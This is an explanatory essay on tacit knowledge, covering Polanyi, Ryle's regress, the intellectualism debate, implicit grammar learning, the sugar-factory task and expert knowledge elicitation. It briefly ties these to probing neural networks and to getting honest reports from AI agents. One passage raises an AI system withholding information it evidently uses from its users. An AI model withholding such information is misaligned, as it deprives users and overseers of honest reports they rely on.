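# Tacit and distributed knowledge: what competent systems know but cannot readily report

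## What does it mean to know something you cannot say?

Tacit knowledge is knowledge that a person or system shows in its behaviour but cannot state when asked. Recognising a face is the usual example. Most people can pick a friend out of a crowd at a glance, but few can say how they recognised them. In *Tacit Knowing*, Michael Polanyi (1962) pointed out that any description they give will also fit millions of other people, even though they could tell their friend apart from all of them. British police at the time had a file of 550 facial features on slides, from which a witness chose the closest eyes, lips and chin to build a composite picture, but the picture was still only one clue among others. Polanyi later summarised the point in the often-quoted remark that we can know more than we can tell.

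Keeping a bicycle upright is Polanyi's other stock case, and here a formula exists. Polanyi (1966), in *The Logic of Tacit Inference*, gives it. A rider who tips to one side by an angle α has to steer into a curve on that side, with a radius r that grows with the square of the speed v and shrinks as the tilt increases:

r ∝ v²/α

To stay balanced at twice the speed, a cyclist should steer a curve four times as wide. Nobody learns to ride by learning this rule, and a rider may have no idea how balancing works, or an entirely wrong idea, and still ride without trouble. But somebody did work out the formula, so "cannot tell" describes the rider and doesn't limit what an outside observer might discover. Polanyi accepted that motion studies can identify some of the muscular acts that make up a skill. His point was that the rider could already perform those acts before anyone had studied them.

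Polanyi thought the rider cannot explain how they balance because their attention is elsewhere. To see a face or keep a balance, a person relies on many clues while attending to something else, such as the face or the road. Some of these clues lie at the edge of vision, where the person could look at them directly. Others, like the contraction of the eye muscles, are never experienced at all. Turning attention to the clues tends to wreck the performance, as when a pianist who concentrates on their fingers seizes up. Polanyi argued that people can teach one another to ride or to read X-rays without putting all of this knowledge into words. He held that pupils have to find the knack by their own effort, and that what they find is the part the teacher could not say.

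Polanyi went on to argue that all knowledge is either tacit or rooted in tacit knowledge, because even a driving manual learnt by heart is useless until the learner connects its words to the pedals. He may be right, but the more modest thesis that some competent performers know things they cannot report is enough to raise the question of reportability.

### A test with two parts

Examples like the cyclist persuade easily, so we should want a test for knowledge that someone cannot state. A workable test requires that the person or system perform reliably on new cases but fail to state the basis of that performance under the best questioning available. Experimental psychologists use a similar test. *Implicit learning of unfamiliar tone sandhi patterns in lexical recognition*, which concerns how people pick up the tone changes of an unfamiliar language, describes the usual rule that knowledge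 counts as implicit if participants judge test items better than chance but cannot report the pattern afterwards.

The requirement that a system succeed on new cases is meant to rule out rote memory and lucky shortcuts. In *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, the philosopher Céline Budding (2025) describes an image classifier that labelled photographs of horses correctly by responding to a watermark that all the horse pictures in its training collection carried. The test pictures came from the same collection, so the shortcut went unnoticed. New cases therefore have to differ from the training cases in the respect that matters, and it takes some thought to work out which respect that is.

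The second part of the test causes more trouble. A person who cannot answer a bad question may still know the answer. Newell and Shanks (2014), in *Unconscious influences on decision making*, set out four requirements for good questioning:

- Reliability: things that leave the behaviour itself alone, such as a wish to please the experimenter, should not sway the answers.
- Relevance: the questions should concern the information that drives the behaviour.
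- Immediacy: they should come during the task or straight after it, before people forget.
- Sensitivity: the person should have the same cues in front of them when answering as when performing.

Relevance is the condition that experimenters most easily miss. Suppose a researcher builds a hidden rule into some strings of letters, and participants learn to sort new strings fairly well but cannot state the rule. They may know the rule unconsciously, but they may instead have judged the new strings by their resemblance to whole strings they remembered, or noticed a few fragments that go together. In that case they never learned the rule, and their failure to state it is little evidence of unconscious knowledge.

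Questions asked after the event can also miss conscious knowledge. People may keep quiet about a hunch they are unsure of, and *Evidence of automatic processing in sequence learning using process-dissociation* warns that the form of a test can stop participants from conveying something they are quite conscious of. One remedy is to ask people how confident they are in each answer. If they are right more often than chance when they say they are guessing, or if their confidence is unrelated to their accuracy, they seem to know something without knowing that they know it.

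Newell and Shanks applied their requirements to several large bodies of research and found little convincing evidence that unconscious influences shape decisions. Augusto (2011), in *Unconscious knowledge*, surveys much of the same literature but treats unconscious knowledge as well established. This disagreement matters when using the test, because a verdict of "tacit" is always provisional. It means that the best questions tried so far have drawn no correct account, and a better question might still draw one.

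The word "basis" is also imprecise. Newell and Shanks's account of decisions separates noticing a cue, knowing that it predicts anything, and knowing how to combine it with other cues. A doctor may see every relevant feature in a mammogram and be able to list them, yet be quite mistaken about how much weight each one carries in the diagnosis. That doctor can report only part of what they know, as is probably normal for experts.

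Performance alone does not show exactly what a system knows. Budding imagines a network that sorts cats from dogs, whose behaviour may fit the rules "pointy ears mean cat" and "slit pupils mean cat" equally well. So one cannot check a report of which rule the network uses against its behaviour alone, because several incompatible reports may fit. Following the philosopher Martin Davies, Budding reserves "tacit knowledge" for cases where some structure inside the system actually produces the pattern in its behaviour. Some philosophers would withhold the word "knowledge" even then, because the system may lack the concepts needed to believe the rule.

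### Four reasons for silence

People may leave knowledge unreported for reasons other than its being tacit. The sociologist Harry Collins (2000), in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust, and the Q of Sapphire*, studied a case that involved several such reasons. A group at Moscow State University had measured how slowly a vibrating sapphire crystal loses its energy, a property physicists call its quality factor, and got values up to 4 × 10⁸. For about twenty years, no laboratory outside Moscow got beyond roughly 5 × 10⁷. A group in Glasgow passed 10⁸ in the summer of 1999, after members of the two teams had spent weeks working side by side.

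Some of what the Glasgow physicists learnt was easy to put into words. The visitor from Moscow hung the crystal from a much shorter thread than they did, and he accepted a poorer vacuum in trial runs, which halved the pumping time. Collins divides such unshared knowledge into two kinds. In the first, the holder keeps it back, either from secrecy or because journals give no room for it. In the second, the two sides attend to different things, so one does not think to mention the thread and the other does not think to ask. Both kinds can be stated fully once the holder has a reason to share what was withheld, or someone asks a better question about what was overlooked.

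In other cases, a knower cannot say what it knows because *the part that speaks has no access to the knowledge*. Augusto's clearest example is blindsight, a condition in which people with certain brain injuries report seeing nothing in part of their visual field. If they are shown a cross there and made to guess what it is, they identify it correctly. The information guides their guess, but they cannot say "I see a cross" because they have no experience of seeing it. Collins describes a less dramatic version in the laboratory, where an experimenter does something in a particular way without realising that it matters, and a visitor copies the habit without either of them noticing.

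Finally, *no words may exist for it*. Polanyi noted that medical students struggle for weeks to make out true shapes in an X-ray of a lung. Their teacher sees the shadow, is aware of seeing it, and can point to it, but has no description that would let a student find the next one unaided. Whether words exist for something always depends on the language and the time. Collins reports the view of "reductionists" that science will one day describe every human ability, and Budding observes that a structure with no name in everyday language might have one in a more technical vocabulary.

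Knowledge is tacit, in the sense used here, when a speaker lacks access to it or words for it. The two problems often occur together, as they do in the cyclist, but they call for different help, because new vocabulary doesn't help a speaker who has no access to what it names. All four kinds of silence can look alike from outside, so when an AI system doesn't tell its users something it evidently uses, that alone doesn't show whether it is withholding the information or can't access it.

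### What a neural network is, and where one might look inside it

A neural network is a program that does its work by multiplying and adding long lists of numbers. Its basic element, a unit, takes in some numbers x₁, x₂, …, multiplies each by a *weight*, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple function f:

a = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b)

The w's are the weights, and b is another adjustable number that people usually count as a weight. The output a is the unit's *activation*. Units sit in layers, and the activations of one layer are the inputs of the next. A network that plays a single Atari game may have only about fourteen thousand weights, while a large language model, the kind of network behind today's chatbots, has many billions.

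Nobody writes these weights by hand. Training usually starts them at random values and improves them by example. A language model receives a stretch of text such as "The Eiffel Tower is in" and gives every word in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. (Strictly, it deals in tokens, which may be fragments of words.) The error L is large if the word that really came next got a low probability. The training program then works out, for every weight, whether a small increase would raise or lower the error, and moves the weight a little in the helpful direction:

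w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w

where η is a small step size. After an enormous number of such steps the model predicts text well, and the weights stay fixed while people use it. The activations, by contrast, are temporary. The network computes new ones for every input, so the weights correspond roughly to what it has learnt and the activations to what it is doing at the moment.

*Fine-tuning* continues the same training procedure on an already trained model, using a narrower set of examples. For example, a general language model might train on thousands of medical questions with good answers. Fine-tuning changes the model's weights, usually with far less computation than the original training took.

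Designers choose a model's training procedure and data, but they do not specify what it learns (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside*). A person who prints out the model's weights sees rows of unlabeled numbers.

One way to look inside a network is to train a *probe*, a simple classifier, on its activations. To find out whether a model registers the tense of a sentence, a researcher runs a few thousand sentences through it, records the activations of one layer each time, and labels each record "past" or "present". The probe is often just a weighted sum of those activations with a cut-off. If it sorts new sentences correctly, the layer contained information about tense. Researchers have also used probes to look for information about parts of speech and sentence length. Barez and colleagues stress that a successful probe needs careful interpretation, because a network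 can carry information that it never uses.

Some researchers have recently tried to use language models to read a network's weights directly. Takehi and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra only the printed weights of small networks and asked it what those networks did. *Same Fix, Different Weights* (2026) repeated the exercise with Claude. Claude could identify familiar kinds of structure, such as which inputs a game-playing network depended on. When asked what data a network had been trained on, it answered with what was likely in general.

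Unlike the Atari network, a language model can answer questions fluently, so a more obvious approach is to ask it how it reached an answer. But it generates its reply through further rounds of the same next-word computation, and training on text does not guarantee that these later rounds draw on whatever produced the earlier answer.

### What "reportable" can mean

People who ask whether a system can report what it knows may be asking for three different things, each more demanding than the last: a correct answer to one question, a description of the method the system used to get that answer, or a full account of everything it has stored.

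Augusto notes that most native speakers are very good at spotting mistakes in their language but cannot say what rules they follow. A native English speaker can immediately tell that "she have gone" is wrong. Asked how they knew, many will say only that it sounds wrong, or will offer a half-remembered rule from school that may not have played any part in their judgment. Nobody can state the complete set of rules they follow, even though they use that same knowledge to judge the sentence.

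A language model that completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" has answered a question. Explaining how it reached that answer is a separate task, and listing every fact and habit in its weights is another. Evidence that a system can do one of these is weak evidence about whether it can do the others, and there is no reason to expect all three to take equal effort.

The question matters in AI safety, the field that tries to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, because it bears on how hard it is to get honest reports from an AI agent. An agent needs an accurate model of the world to act well in it. If it already has one, the argument goes, honest reporting should need only a readout, a small addition that turns what the agent already holds into answers people can understand. How plausible this is depends on the kind of report. A readout that reports whether a valve is open has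 to do much less than one that explains how the agent decided to open it.

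## Is knowing how to do something just knowing facts?

If a skill is a stock of facts, sentences could in principle express what a skilled person knows, and the right question might bring it out. Otherwise, no amount of questioning will bring out all of it. Philosophers have argued over this since the 1940s. They contrast *know-that*, which is knowing that a statement is true (Turin is in Italy), with *know-how*, which is knowing how to do something (swim, or make an omelette). *Intellectualists* hold that know-how is one kind of know-that, and *anti-intellectualists* deny it.

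The modern dispute began with *Knowing How and Knowing That*, an address by the Oxford philosopher Gilbert Ryle (1945). Ryle asked what truths a clever chess player knows that would be news to a stupid opponent. The clever player could pass on every rule and maxim they could think of, and the opponent might learn and recite them all but still play badly. Ryle also rejected a possible intellectualist reply, that the opponent had only memorised the maxims and would improve by thinking about them seriously during the game. He argued that a poor player would probably not think of the right maxim at the right moment, and might not see how to apply it if they did.

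### Ryle's regress

Could the missing ability to apply a maxim be knowledge of one more fact? Ryle thought this led to an infinite regress, and repeated the argument in *The Concept of Mind* (1949). Philosophers disagree about its exact form. This version follows a reconstruction in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How*:

1. Whenever a person does something, they use their knowledge of how to do it.
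2. Knowing how to do something consists in knowing some proposition, meaning something that can be true or false. (This is intellectualism.)
3. To use their knowledge of a proposition, a person must first consider that proposition.
4. Considering a proposition is itself something a person does.

Suppose a chess player moves their king to safety. By premise 1, they use their know-how, which by premise 2 is knowledge of a proposition, perhaps that a king in the middle of the board is in danger. By premise 3, they must first consider that proposition. But considering it is also something they do, so it uses know-how too. That know-how is knowledge of a second proposition, which they must consider first, and so on. The player would never make a move. Since people do play chess, at least one premise is false. Ryle rejected premises 2 and 3. He compared the intellectualist's position to a world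 in which nobody can start by borrowing money because nobody has any.

Ryle also adapted a puzzle from Lewis Carroll. A pupil understands an argument's premises and its conclusion, but can't see that the conclusion follows. The teacher adds that if the premises are true, so is the conclusion. The pupil accepts this but still can't see that the conclusion follows, and adding more truths of the same sort doesn't help. Ryle concluded that knowing a rule of inference is being able to make the inference. Hertzberg (2023), in *Acting automatically*, makes the general point using instruction manuals. If every skill needed instructions, following those instructions would need instructions too, so people must be able to exercise some skills without any.

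### Which premise should go?

Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson, who revived intellectualism in 2001, attacked the premise that doing anything uses know-how. A clumsy person who trips and tumbles isn't using any knowledge of how to tumble, whereas a clown who tumbles on purpose is. So the premise is plausible only for intentional actions. The regress then stops if people can consider a proposition without intending to. For example, a driver can brake at a red light without intending to consider the proposition that the light is red.

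In *Against intellectualism*, Noë (2005) replied that people can consider a proposition unconsciously, and that this is still something they do, unlike digestion, which merely happens inside them. This would save the regress argument only if people performed such an unconscious act every time they used a fact, and it is hard to see why we should believe they do.

The premise that people must consider a fact before using it is weaker still. Carl Ginet pointed out in 1975 that a person leaving a room turns the knob and pushes because they know this opens the door, without considering that fact. Weatherson writes in *Intellectual Skill and the Rylean Regress* that most philosophers think Ginet more or less settled the matter.

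Weatherson doesn't think the question is settled, because the regress can start again from a premise about *intelligent* performance, which is closer to what Ryle wrote. Stanley's answer, in a 2011 book, was that the mind triggers the relevant knowledge automatically. He argued that triggering can go well or badly but can't be intelligent or stupid, so it needs no know-how of its own. Weatherson thinks that in ordinary cases it can be intelligent or stupid. For example, Suzy is asked whether Jill's party will be a success. She remembers that Jack usually ruins parties, then that he is away in Ohio, and says yes. It is smart of her to think of Jack, and it would be stupid to start worrying about an alien invasion, although she wouldn't choose either thought deliberately.

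The most serious objection to automatic mechanisms is that they end the regress by leaving the skill itself unexplained. Experts differ from novices largely in which considerations come to mind, and when. Fridland (2013), in *Problems with Intellectualism*, argues that Stanley's mechanisms can't provide an adequate intellectualist account of skilful action. Fridland (2014), in *They've lost control*, adds that Stanley reduces control to something passive, although control of attention and movement is part of what makes an action skilled. Julia Tanney similarly argues in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Some Problems in Contemporary Work on Knowing-How and Knowing-That* that if a hidden mechanism applies the right rule at the right time, its success is as mysterious as the skill was.

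Intellectualists reply that their critics see factual knowledge as too passive. On their view, knowing a fact partly consists in being ready to act on it, so there may be no need for a separate skill of applying it. Weatherson grants that knowledge involves such readiness but describes a mathematics student, Bob, who knows that a certain kind of puzzle often gets easier if one rewrites fractions as pairs of whole numbers. Bob would say so at once if anyone asked. But nobody asks, the idea never occurs to him, and he fails to solve the puzzle because he lacks the skill of applying what he knows.

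Stanley also turns the regress on his opponents by asking why, if using a fact takes a further skill, using a skill doesn't take another. Weatherson answers that a skill is a disposition, like a string's disposition to sound middle C when struck, and nothing has to come between the blow and the note. I think this is right, but, as Weatherson accepts, knowledge of facts could in theory stop the regress in the same way. The regress argument is therefore effective against the idea that thinking must come before every intelligent act, but much less effective against intellectualism itself.

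### Knowing a way, and knowing it practically

Stanley and Williamson begin their case for intellectualism with grammar. "Mary knows where to find an Italian newspaper" means she knows an answer to the question of where she could find one. If "Mary knows how to swim" works the same way, it means she knows an answer to the question of how she could swim. On their account, a person knows how to do something if, for some suitable way *w* of doing it, they know that *w* is a way for them to do it.

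As it stands, this account makes know-how too easy to get. Suppose a swimming instructor points at someone doing the crawl and truly tells a beginner, "That is a way you could swim too." The beginner believes the instructor and now knows, of a way to swim, that it is a way for them to swim, but they would still sink. Rusu (2025), in *Practical Modes of Presentation*, makes the same point about football, where knowing that one should kick the ball in a certain way is not always knowing how to score.

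Stanley and Williamson therefore add that the person must know the fact under a *practical mode of presentation*. A mode of presentation is a way of having something in mind. Suppose John sees a man with burning trousers in a mirror and doesn't realise the man is himself. He believes that *that man's* trousers are on fire but not that *his own* are, although many philosophers think the two beliefs concern the same fact. He will reach for water only when he grasps the fact in the second way. Similarly, a beginner watching a cyclist and the cyclist herself may both know that this is a way to ride, but only the cyclist has it in mind in the way that guides riding.

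Glick, in *Practical modes of presentation*, tries several accounts of this practical way of thinking and finds none that works. It can't be a matter of feeling one's own limbs move, because people also know how to do calculations, and some people who have lost that bodily sense have learned to move without it. It also can't be a matter of remembering what the action feels like, since a man who last wiggled his ears years ago may have forgotten the feeling and still know how to do it. Glick's more important worry is that someone who can hammer may be able to think "*this* is how to hammer" because they already know how. In that case, the thought results from the know-how and can't be what the know-how consists in. The philosopher John Koethe had complained earlier that the phrase "practical mode of presentation" brings know-how back into the account.

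Carlotta Pavese has tried to clarify the idea by comparing a practical way of thinking to a computer program. A program breaks a task down into the smallest operations the system can carry out and specifies how to combine them. On Pavese's proposal, a person represents a task practically when they represent it through instructions they can already execute. This makes the idea clearer, but it also builds the ability to do the task into the way of knowing it. Early intellectualists had wanted to keep knowledge and ability apart, and cited a pianist who loses her arms but still knows how to play. Noë thought she was more like a pianist who has lost her piano, because she keeps the ability but can't exercise it.

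Ability alone isn't enough for knowing how, either. Katherine Hawley imagined Susie, who tries to annoy Joe by smoking. Joe doesn't mind smoke, but her unconscious tapping on the cigarette packet infuriates him. Susie reliably annoys Joe but doesn't know how to, apparently because she has no idea that the tapping is what bothers him. This case gives intellectualists some encouragement.

The case of H.M., a patient in memory research, suggests that knowing how to do something is more than knowing facts. After brain surgery he could no longer form new memories of facts or events, yet over ten trials he got better at tracing a star that he could see only in a mirror. He had not gained any facts about how to do it. Intellectualists correctly note that his performance depended on knowing some facts, since someone had to tell him what the task was at the start of each trial, but this doesn't explain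 why he improved. Stanley himself, writing with the neuroscientist John Krakauer, seems to accept that know-how involves more than the kind of knowledge H.M. could no longer acquire.

### Can the skilled person say it?

Even if the intellectualists are right, it doesn't follow that skilled people can state what they know. Glick expands on Stanley's example of a pianist who plays an intricate passage and is later surprised to read an exact description of which fingers pressed which keys, and when. If she already knew those movements in a practical way, that knowledge didn't enable her to describe them, and she had to learn the description separately.

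Skilled performers can even hold false beliefs about their own method. Ball players believe they keep their eyes on the ball the whole time, but their gaze jumps ahead of it. Some critics take this as evidence that know-how doesn't require belief. Intellectualists can answer that the players also have a correct belief about their method, in the weak sense that they are disposed to act as if it works. But if belief requires only that, someone can know a fact and be unable to report it, or sincerely report the opposite.

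Stanley suggests that a skilled person can always say *something*. A punch-drunk boxer can act out his style and say, "This is the way I fight against a southpaw." This is a kind of report, and a pupil in the gym might learn from it, but it would be useless in writing. A single demonstration may also show only part of the method.

If the anti-intellectualists are right, even a complete list of facts would not pass on the skill. Mark can tell John that Turin is in northern Italy, and John then knows it too, but Mark can't make John a swimmer by telling him how to swim. Ryle's explanation was that teachers can instruct people in truths but have to train them in methods. Intellectualists also expect telling to fail, but they attribute the failure to the practical mode of presentation, which can't be conveyed by telling. They compare this to witnessing a murder, since a witness can't pass on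 all of their knowledge to someone who only hears about it.

The dispute doesn't settle whether *someone else* could describe the skill. Ryle held that it is always possible in principle to explain why a skilled person tends to succeed, though he is sometimes remembered as having put skill beyond description. Izaak Walton did it for fishing, Mrs Beeton for cooking and Aristotle for reasoning. Ryle thought such principles were useful mainly to learners, and that a good cook might lack the abilities needed to find them and explain them to others. A good description also doesn't have to match anything in the performer's head. Polanyi's formula fits how cyclists ride, but on Martin Davies's definition that isn't enough to show that they tacitly know it.

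### Which kinds could someone write down?

Harry Collins, who studied the sapphire experiments, later sorted tacit knowledge into three kinds in *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, based on what stands in the way of writing it down.

*Relational* tacit knowledge goes unsaid for no deep reason, like the shorter thread that the Glasgow physicists hadn't thought to ask about. Its holders could write much of it down, at least a piece at a time, so strictly it isn't tacit. Collins includes it because learners have to spend time with someone who knows it, as they do with other kinds of tacit knowledge.

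*Somatic* tacit knowledge depends on what human bodies and brains can do, as with balancing on a bicycle. Collins thinks that people could in principle make this explicit too. No human can ride by following Polanyi's formula, but a robot with faster reactions might, and for Collins that makes the skill less tacit. Thornton (2013), in *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms*, objects that Collins has switched from discussing the knowledge to discussing the task. Skilled typists know where the keys are but can't recite the layout, and an engineer building a typing machine wouldn't change that. I think Thornton is right, because an engineer's description may be all that another engineer needs, but it doesn't enable typists to report what they know.

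*Collective* tacit knowledge belongs to a society, and individuals pick it up by living in it. In a magazine article quoted in Knowledge Problem's *New Work on Tacit Knowledge* (2010), Collins gives the example of cycling in traffic. Cyclists need a feel for unspoken conventions that vary from place to place and that nobody could describe moment by moment. Collins thinks this is the only kind of tacit knowledge that people can't make explicit "as far as we can foresee", though he allows that some future genius may prove him wrong. He bases this view on how much such judgments depend on context. A city could print a guide to its drivers' habits, but readers would still have to judge when each habit applied.

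Most real skills mix all three kinds. Collins uses the example of a master baker. A machine can take over much of the baker's work, but Collins thinks it can't judge how far a loaf may fall short and still be acceptable, because that depends on the standards of the people who will eat it.

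## Do people learn rules they cannot state, and can experts be helped to state them?

Nobody has a complete list of what a baker or a cyclist knows, so it is hard to tell how much they leave out when they describe what they do. The psychologist Arthur Reber avoided this problem in 1967 by inventing the rules that people had to learn. Participants memorised strings of letters that looked arbitrary but followed hidden rules. They were then told that the rules existed, but not what they were, and had to judge whether new strings obeyed them. They did much better than chance, although they couldn't state the rules. Reber called this *implicit learning*, and researchers have since adapted the idea to test language models.

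### Sorting strings by a hidden grammar

Reber's rules took the form of a *finite-state grammar*, which works like a small map. Each place on the map, or state, allows certain letters, and each letter leads to another state. To make a string, one starts at state 1, picks any letter that the state allows, moves to wherever it leads, and carries on until a state allows one to stop. This is a simplified version of a grammar that Reber used in several later experiments:

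| State | What may come next |
| --- | --- |
| 1 (start) | M, leading to state 2; or V, leading to state 3 |
| 2 | T, staying in state 2; or V, leading to state 4 |
| 3 | X, leading to state 5 |
| 4 | stop; or T and then stop; or R, leading to state 3 |
| 5 | stop; or R, staying in state 5; or M and then stop |

MTTVRX is grammatical. M leads to state 2, the two Ts stay there, V leads to state 4, R to state 3 and X to state 5, where the string may end. VXRM is grammatical too. MTXR breaks the rules because state 2 doesn't allow an X. No grammatical string has a T followed by an X. VRXM also breaks the rules, but less obviously, because each pair of neighbouring letters in it (VR, RX and XM) appears in some grammatical string. It is ungrammatical because a V at the start leads to state 3, where only an X can follow.

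Dienes and Berry's (1997) review, *Implicit learning*, puts the accuracy in Reber's first study at 69%, where guessing would give 50%. That figure seems to count only the strings that people judged correctly both times they saw them, so their overall accuracy was higher. Several later experiments found 60% to 63%. Reber and a colleague also tested some people two years after they had spent 10 to 15 minutes with the strings, and these people still did better than chance.

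Reber often asked participants how they had decided. They could explain some of what they knew, especially about letters that tended to go together, but Reber concluded that they couldn't explain all of it. A group led by Robert Mathews measured this gap in 1989. Their participants stopped after every ten strings to give full instructions for the task, and a partner who had never studied any strings then tried to follow the instructions. The partners scored well above chance and improved as the instructions did, but never caught up with the people instructing them.

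In *Implicit and Explicit Knowledge Bases in Artificial Grammar Learning*, Dienes, Broadbent and Berry (1991) asked participants to classify 100 strings and then describe their rules and strategies as fully as possible. The participants classified 63% of the strings correctly, but their stated rules, applied mechanically to the same task, got 53% right. Guessing would have got 50%, so the stated rules account for only three of the participants' 13 points above chance.

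### Perhaps they never learned the grammar

Reber thought that people had unconsciously learned the grammar's structure. Perruchet and Pacteau (1990), in *Synthetic Grammar Learning*, suspected that people had learned something much simpler. Someone who has only noticed which letters go together will reject MTXR because TX looks unfamiliar, without needing to know anything about the grammar's states.

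In their first experiment, some students studied 20 grammatical strings for ten minutes. Others saw only separate pairs of letters, each shown about as often as it occurred in the strings, so they could hardly have worked out how a whole string is put together. Both groups then judged whether the same new strings were grammatical. Some of these began with a forbidden letter, which the pair group had no way of spotting. On the rest, the pair group got 61% right and the string group 59%.

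The next experiment used test strings with both kinds of fault, including MTXR and VRXM. Perruchet and Pacteau scored people by subtracting the percentage of good strings they rejected from the percentage of bad strings they rejected, so that guessing gives zero. People who had studied whole strings scored about 20 when the fault was a forbidden pair, but only 7 when it was a permitted pair in the wrong place. The control group, who had studied random strings, scored around zero. So people do learn a little about position, apparently mostly about how strings begin.

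Perruchet and Pacteau then tested whether people know the pairs consciously. Another 58 students studied the strings and then rated all 25 possible pairs on a six-point scale, from certain they had never seen the pair to certain they had. Pairs from the strings averaged 4.4 and the others 3.3. The researchers used each student's ratings to simulate a judge who rejects any string containing an unrecognised pair. The simulated judges scored 18.9 on the standard test, compared with 17.2 for real participants. These scores are close, but the researchers adjusted what counted as "unrecognised" for each student so that the simulated judges would reject a realistic number of strings.

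Letter pairs can't be the whole explanation. Dienes and Berry cite experiments in which people who had studied whole strings could still classify when the grammar appeared in a new kind of material, whereas people who had studied pairs could not. But pairs seem to account for most of the performance on the standard test, and people can report them when asked about them one at a time. The participants whose written rules scored only 53% probably knew many of the same pairs but didn't think to mention them, or weren't sure enough of them to do so.

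### What a fair test has to ask

Shanks and St. John (1994), in *Characteristics of dissociable human learning systems*, turned this kind of criticism into two criteria, which Newell and Shanks later expanded into their four requirements. The *information criterion* requires a test to be relevant, so asking for the rules of the grammar fails it if people were using letter pairs. The *sensitivity criterion* requires a test to pick up all the relevant conscious knowledge, including what people hold with little confidence. An open question such as "how did you do it?" tends to fail it. Shanks and St. John applied both criteria to the research and found no satisfactory demonstration of unconscious learning.

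Dienes and Berry agree that people can often pick out the right answer in a well-aimed test, but they think it matters more whether people *know that they know*, which researchers try to find out by asking how confident they are. They admit that convincing evidence was still lacking, even by this standard. They suggest that people who think they are guessing report so little because they wouldn't know what questions to ask themselves. If that is right, an outsider who does know what to ask could learn a good deal from them.

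### Running a sugar factory

The information criterion also causes trouble for the other famous experiment in this field. Participants manage a simulated sugar factory by choosing how many workers to employ, and try to keep output at 9,000 tons. Buchner, Funke and Berry (1995), in *Negative Correlations between Control Performance and Verbalizable Knowledge*, give the equation behind it:

Pₜ = 2Wₜ − Pₜ₋₁

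Here Wₜ is the current workforce in hundreds and Pₜ the resulting output in thousands of tons. Both run from 1 to 12, and any output beyond those limits is set to the nearest one. On about two thirds of turns the computer also adds or subtracts 1,000 tons at random.

Suppose the factory is producing 6,000 tons and the manager takes on 900 workers. Output rises to 2 × 9 − 6 = 12, or 12,000 tons. If the manager keeps the same 900 workers, output then falls to 2 × 9 − 12 = 6, or 6,000 tons. A steady workforce makes production swing up and down, which most people don't expect from a factory.

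Berry and Broadbent (1984), in *On the Relationship between Task Performance and Associated Verbalizable Knowledge*, found that practice made people significantly better at controlling systems like this but no better at answering written questions about them. Verbal instruction improved people's answers but not their control, unless they also talked aloud while they worked. Talking aloud by itself made no difference. They also found that better controllers tended to give worse answers, which some psychologists took as a sign of two separate learning systems that interfere with each other.

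Buchner and colleagues had a more mundane explanation, which was that good controllers see fewer of the situations covered by the questions. A typical question gave the current workforce as 600 and output as 6,000 tons, and asked what would happen with 900 workers. The questions were sampled from all 144 combinations of output and workforce. Good controllers spend most of their time near 9,000 tons, while bad controllers move through more of the combinations. In an experiment with 38 students, each student met between 9 and 28 different combinations in a block of 30 turns. As predicted, better controllers met fewer, and people who had met more answered more questions correctly, though a second experiment showed that the pattern holds only under certain conditions.

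So the questionnaire asked good controllers about situations they had rarely been in. This doesn't explain all of Berry and Broadbent's findings, such as why instruction improved people's answers but not their control. That result looks more like the case of Weatherson's student Bob, who knew a useful fact that didn't occur to him when he needed it. Still, Marescaux (1997), in *Can Dynamic Control Task Knowledge be Communicated?*, looked at the later sugar factory studies and concluded that people do have conscious access to what they learn in the task.

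### Too few participants

Even a well-aimed test can miss conscious knowledge if it is too short or too few people take it. *Underpowered samples, false negatives, and unconscious learning* (Vadillo, Konstantinidis and Shanks, 2015) showed that this is a serious problem in experiments on visual search. Participants look for a T among scattered Ls. Some layouts repeat, and people gradually find the T faster in those than in new ones. At the end, the experimenter shows them old and new layouts and asks which ones they recognise, or asks them to guess where the T would be. If they don't do significantly better than chance, the experimenter usually concludes that the learning was unconscious.

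Vadillo and colleagues collected 181 statistical analyses of such tests from 73 studies. If people knew nothing, about 5% of the analyses would have been significant by luck, but 21.5% were. On average, people scored about 0.31 standard deviations above chance. The typical test had 16 participants, which gives only about a one in five chance of detecting an effect of that size. Raising this to four in five would take at least 66 participants.

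Some experimenters had tried to get round the problem by selecting only the participants who scored at or below chance on the awareness test, and showing that these people had got faster too. Vadillo and colleagues simulated 1,000 people to show why this doesn't work. Each simulated person had a single memory strength *s*, which affected both their speed and their recognition score:

speed gain (in milliseconds) = 100s + 30e₁

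recognition score = 0.3s + e₂

The e's are random errors, and they largely determine the recognition score because *s* has so little weight in it. Simulated people with recognition scores of zero or less still gained about 70 milliseconds, compared with 100 for the whole group. Many of them had the memory but were unlucky on the recognition test. An experimenter would have called their learning unconscious, even though the same memory contributed to both results.

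Taken individually, most of the tests slightly favoured the view that people were unaware, which counts against the critics, though none favoured it strongly. People who recognise a layout slightly more often than chance may also still be unable to describe it. Vadillo and colleagues suggest that people remember only two or three of the twelve repeated layouts, which would be enough to produce a small effect. Because these experiments tested visual search, they don't show how many participants in the grammar studies knew what they were doing. *Unconscious or underpowered?* raises the same concern about another visual search task, and *The Challenge of Inferring Unconscious Mental Processes* argues that, with few exceptions, researchers have paid very little attention to whether their methods for inferring unconscious processes are adequate.

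### Getting knowledge out of experts

Computer scientists ran into the same difficulty in the 1970s and 1980s when they were building *expert systems*, programs meant to reproduce a specialist's judgment with hundreds of if-then rules. One of the rules in MYCIN, a Stanford program for diagnosing infections, was roughly that if a bacterium is rod-shaped, Gram-negative and grows without oxygen, it may well be Bacteroides. To get such rules, a "knowledge engineer" would interview a doctor, write some down, run the program on real cases, and take its mistakes back to the doctor, who might then think of an exception that had never come up. This was so slow that people in the field called it the *knowledge acquisition bottleneck*.

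Some researchers tried to avoid interviewing experts. In 1980 Ryszard Michalski and Richard Chilausky gave a program a few hundred descriptions of diseased soybean plants, with the correct diagnosis for each. The rules the program worked out diagnosed new cases more accurately than rules the two men had got from a plant pathologist.

Others tried to question experts better, using *cognitive task analysis*, a family of methods for interviewing and observing them. The interviewer might take the expert through one real case and ask at each point what they noticed, what else they could have done and what a beginner would get wrong. A general question like "how do you do this?" can miss steps because long practice makes the steps of a skill run together, so experts no longer notice them individually. Research in a variety of fields suggests that experts often leave out critical information about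 their judgments and decisions, according to *The Use of Cognitive Task Analysis to Improve Instructional Descriptions of Procedures* (Clark, Pugh and colleagues, 2012).

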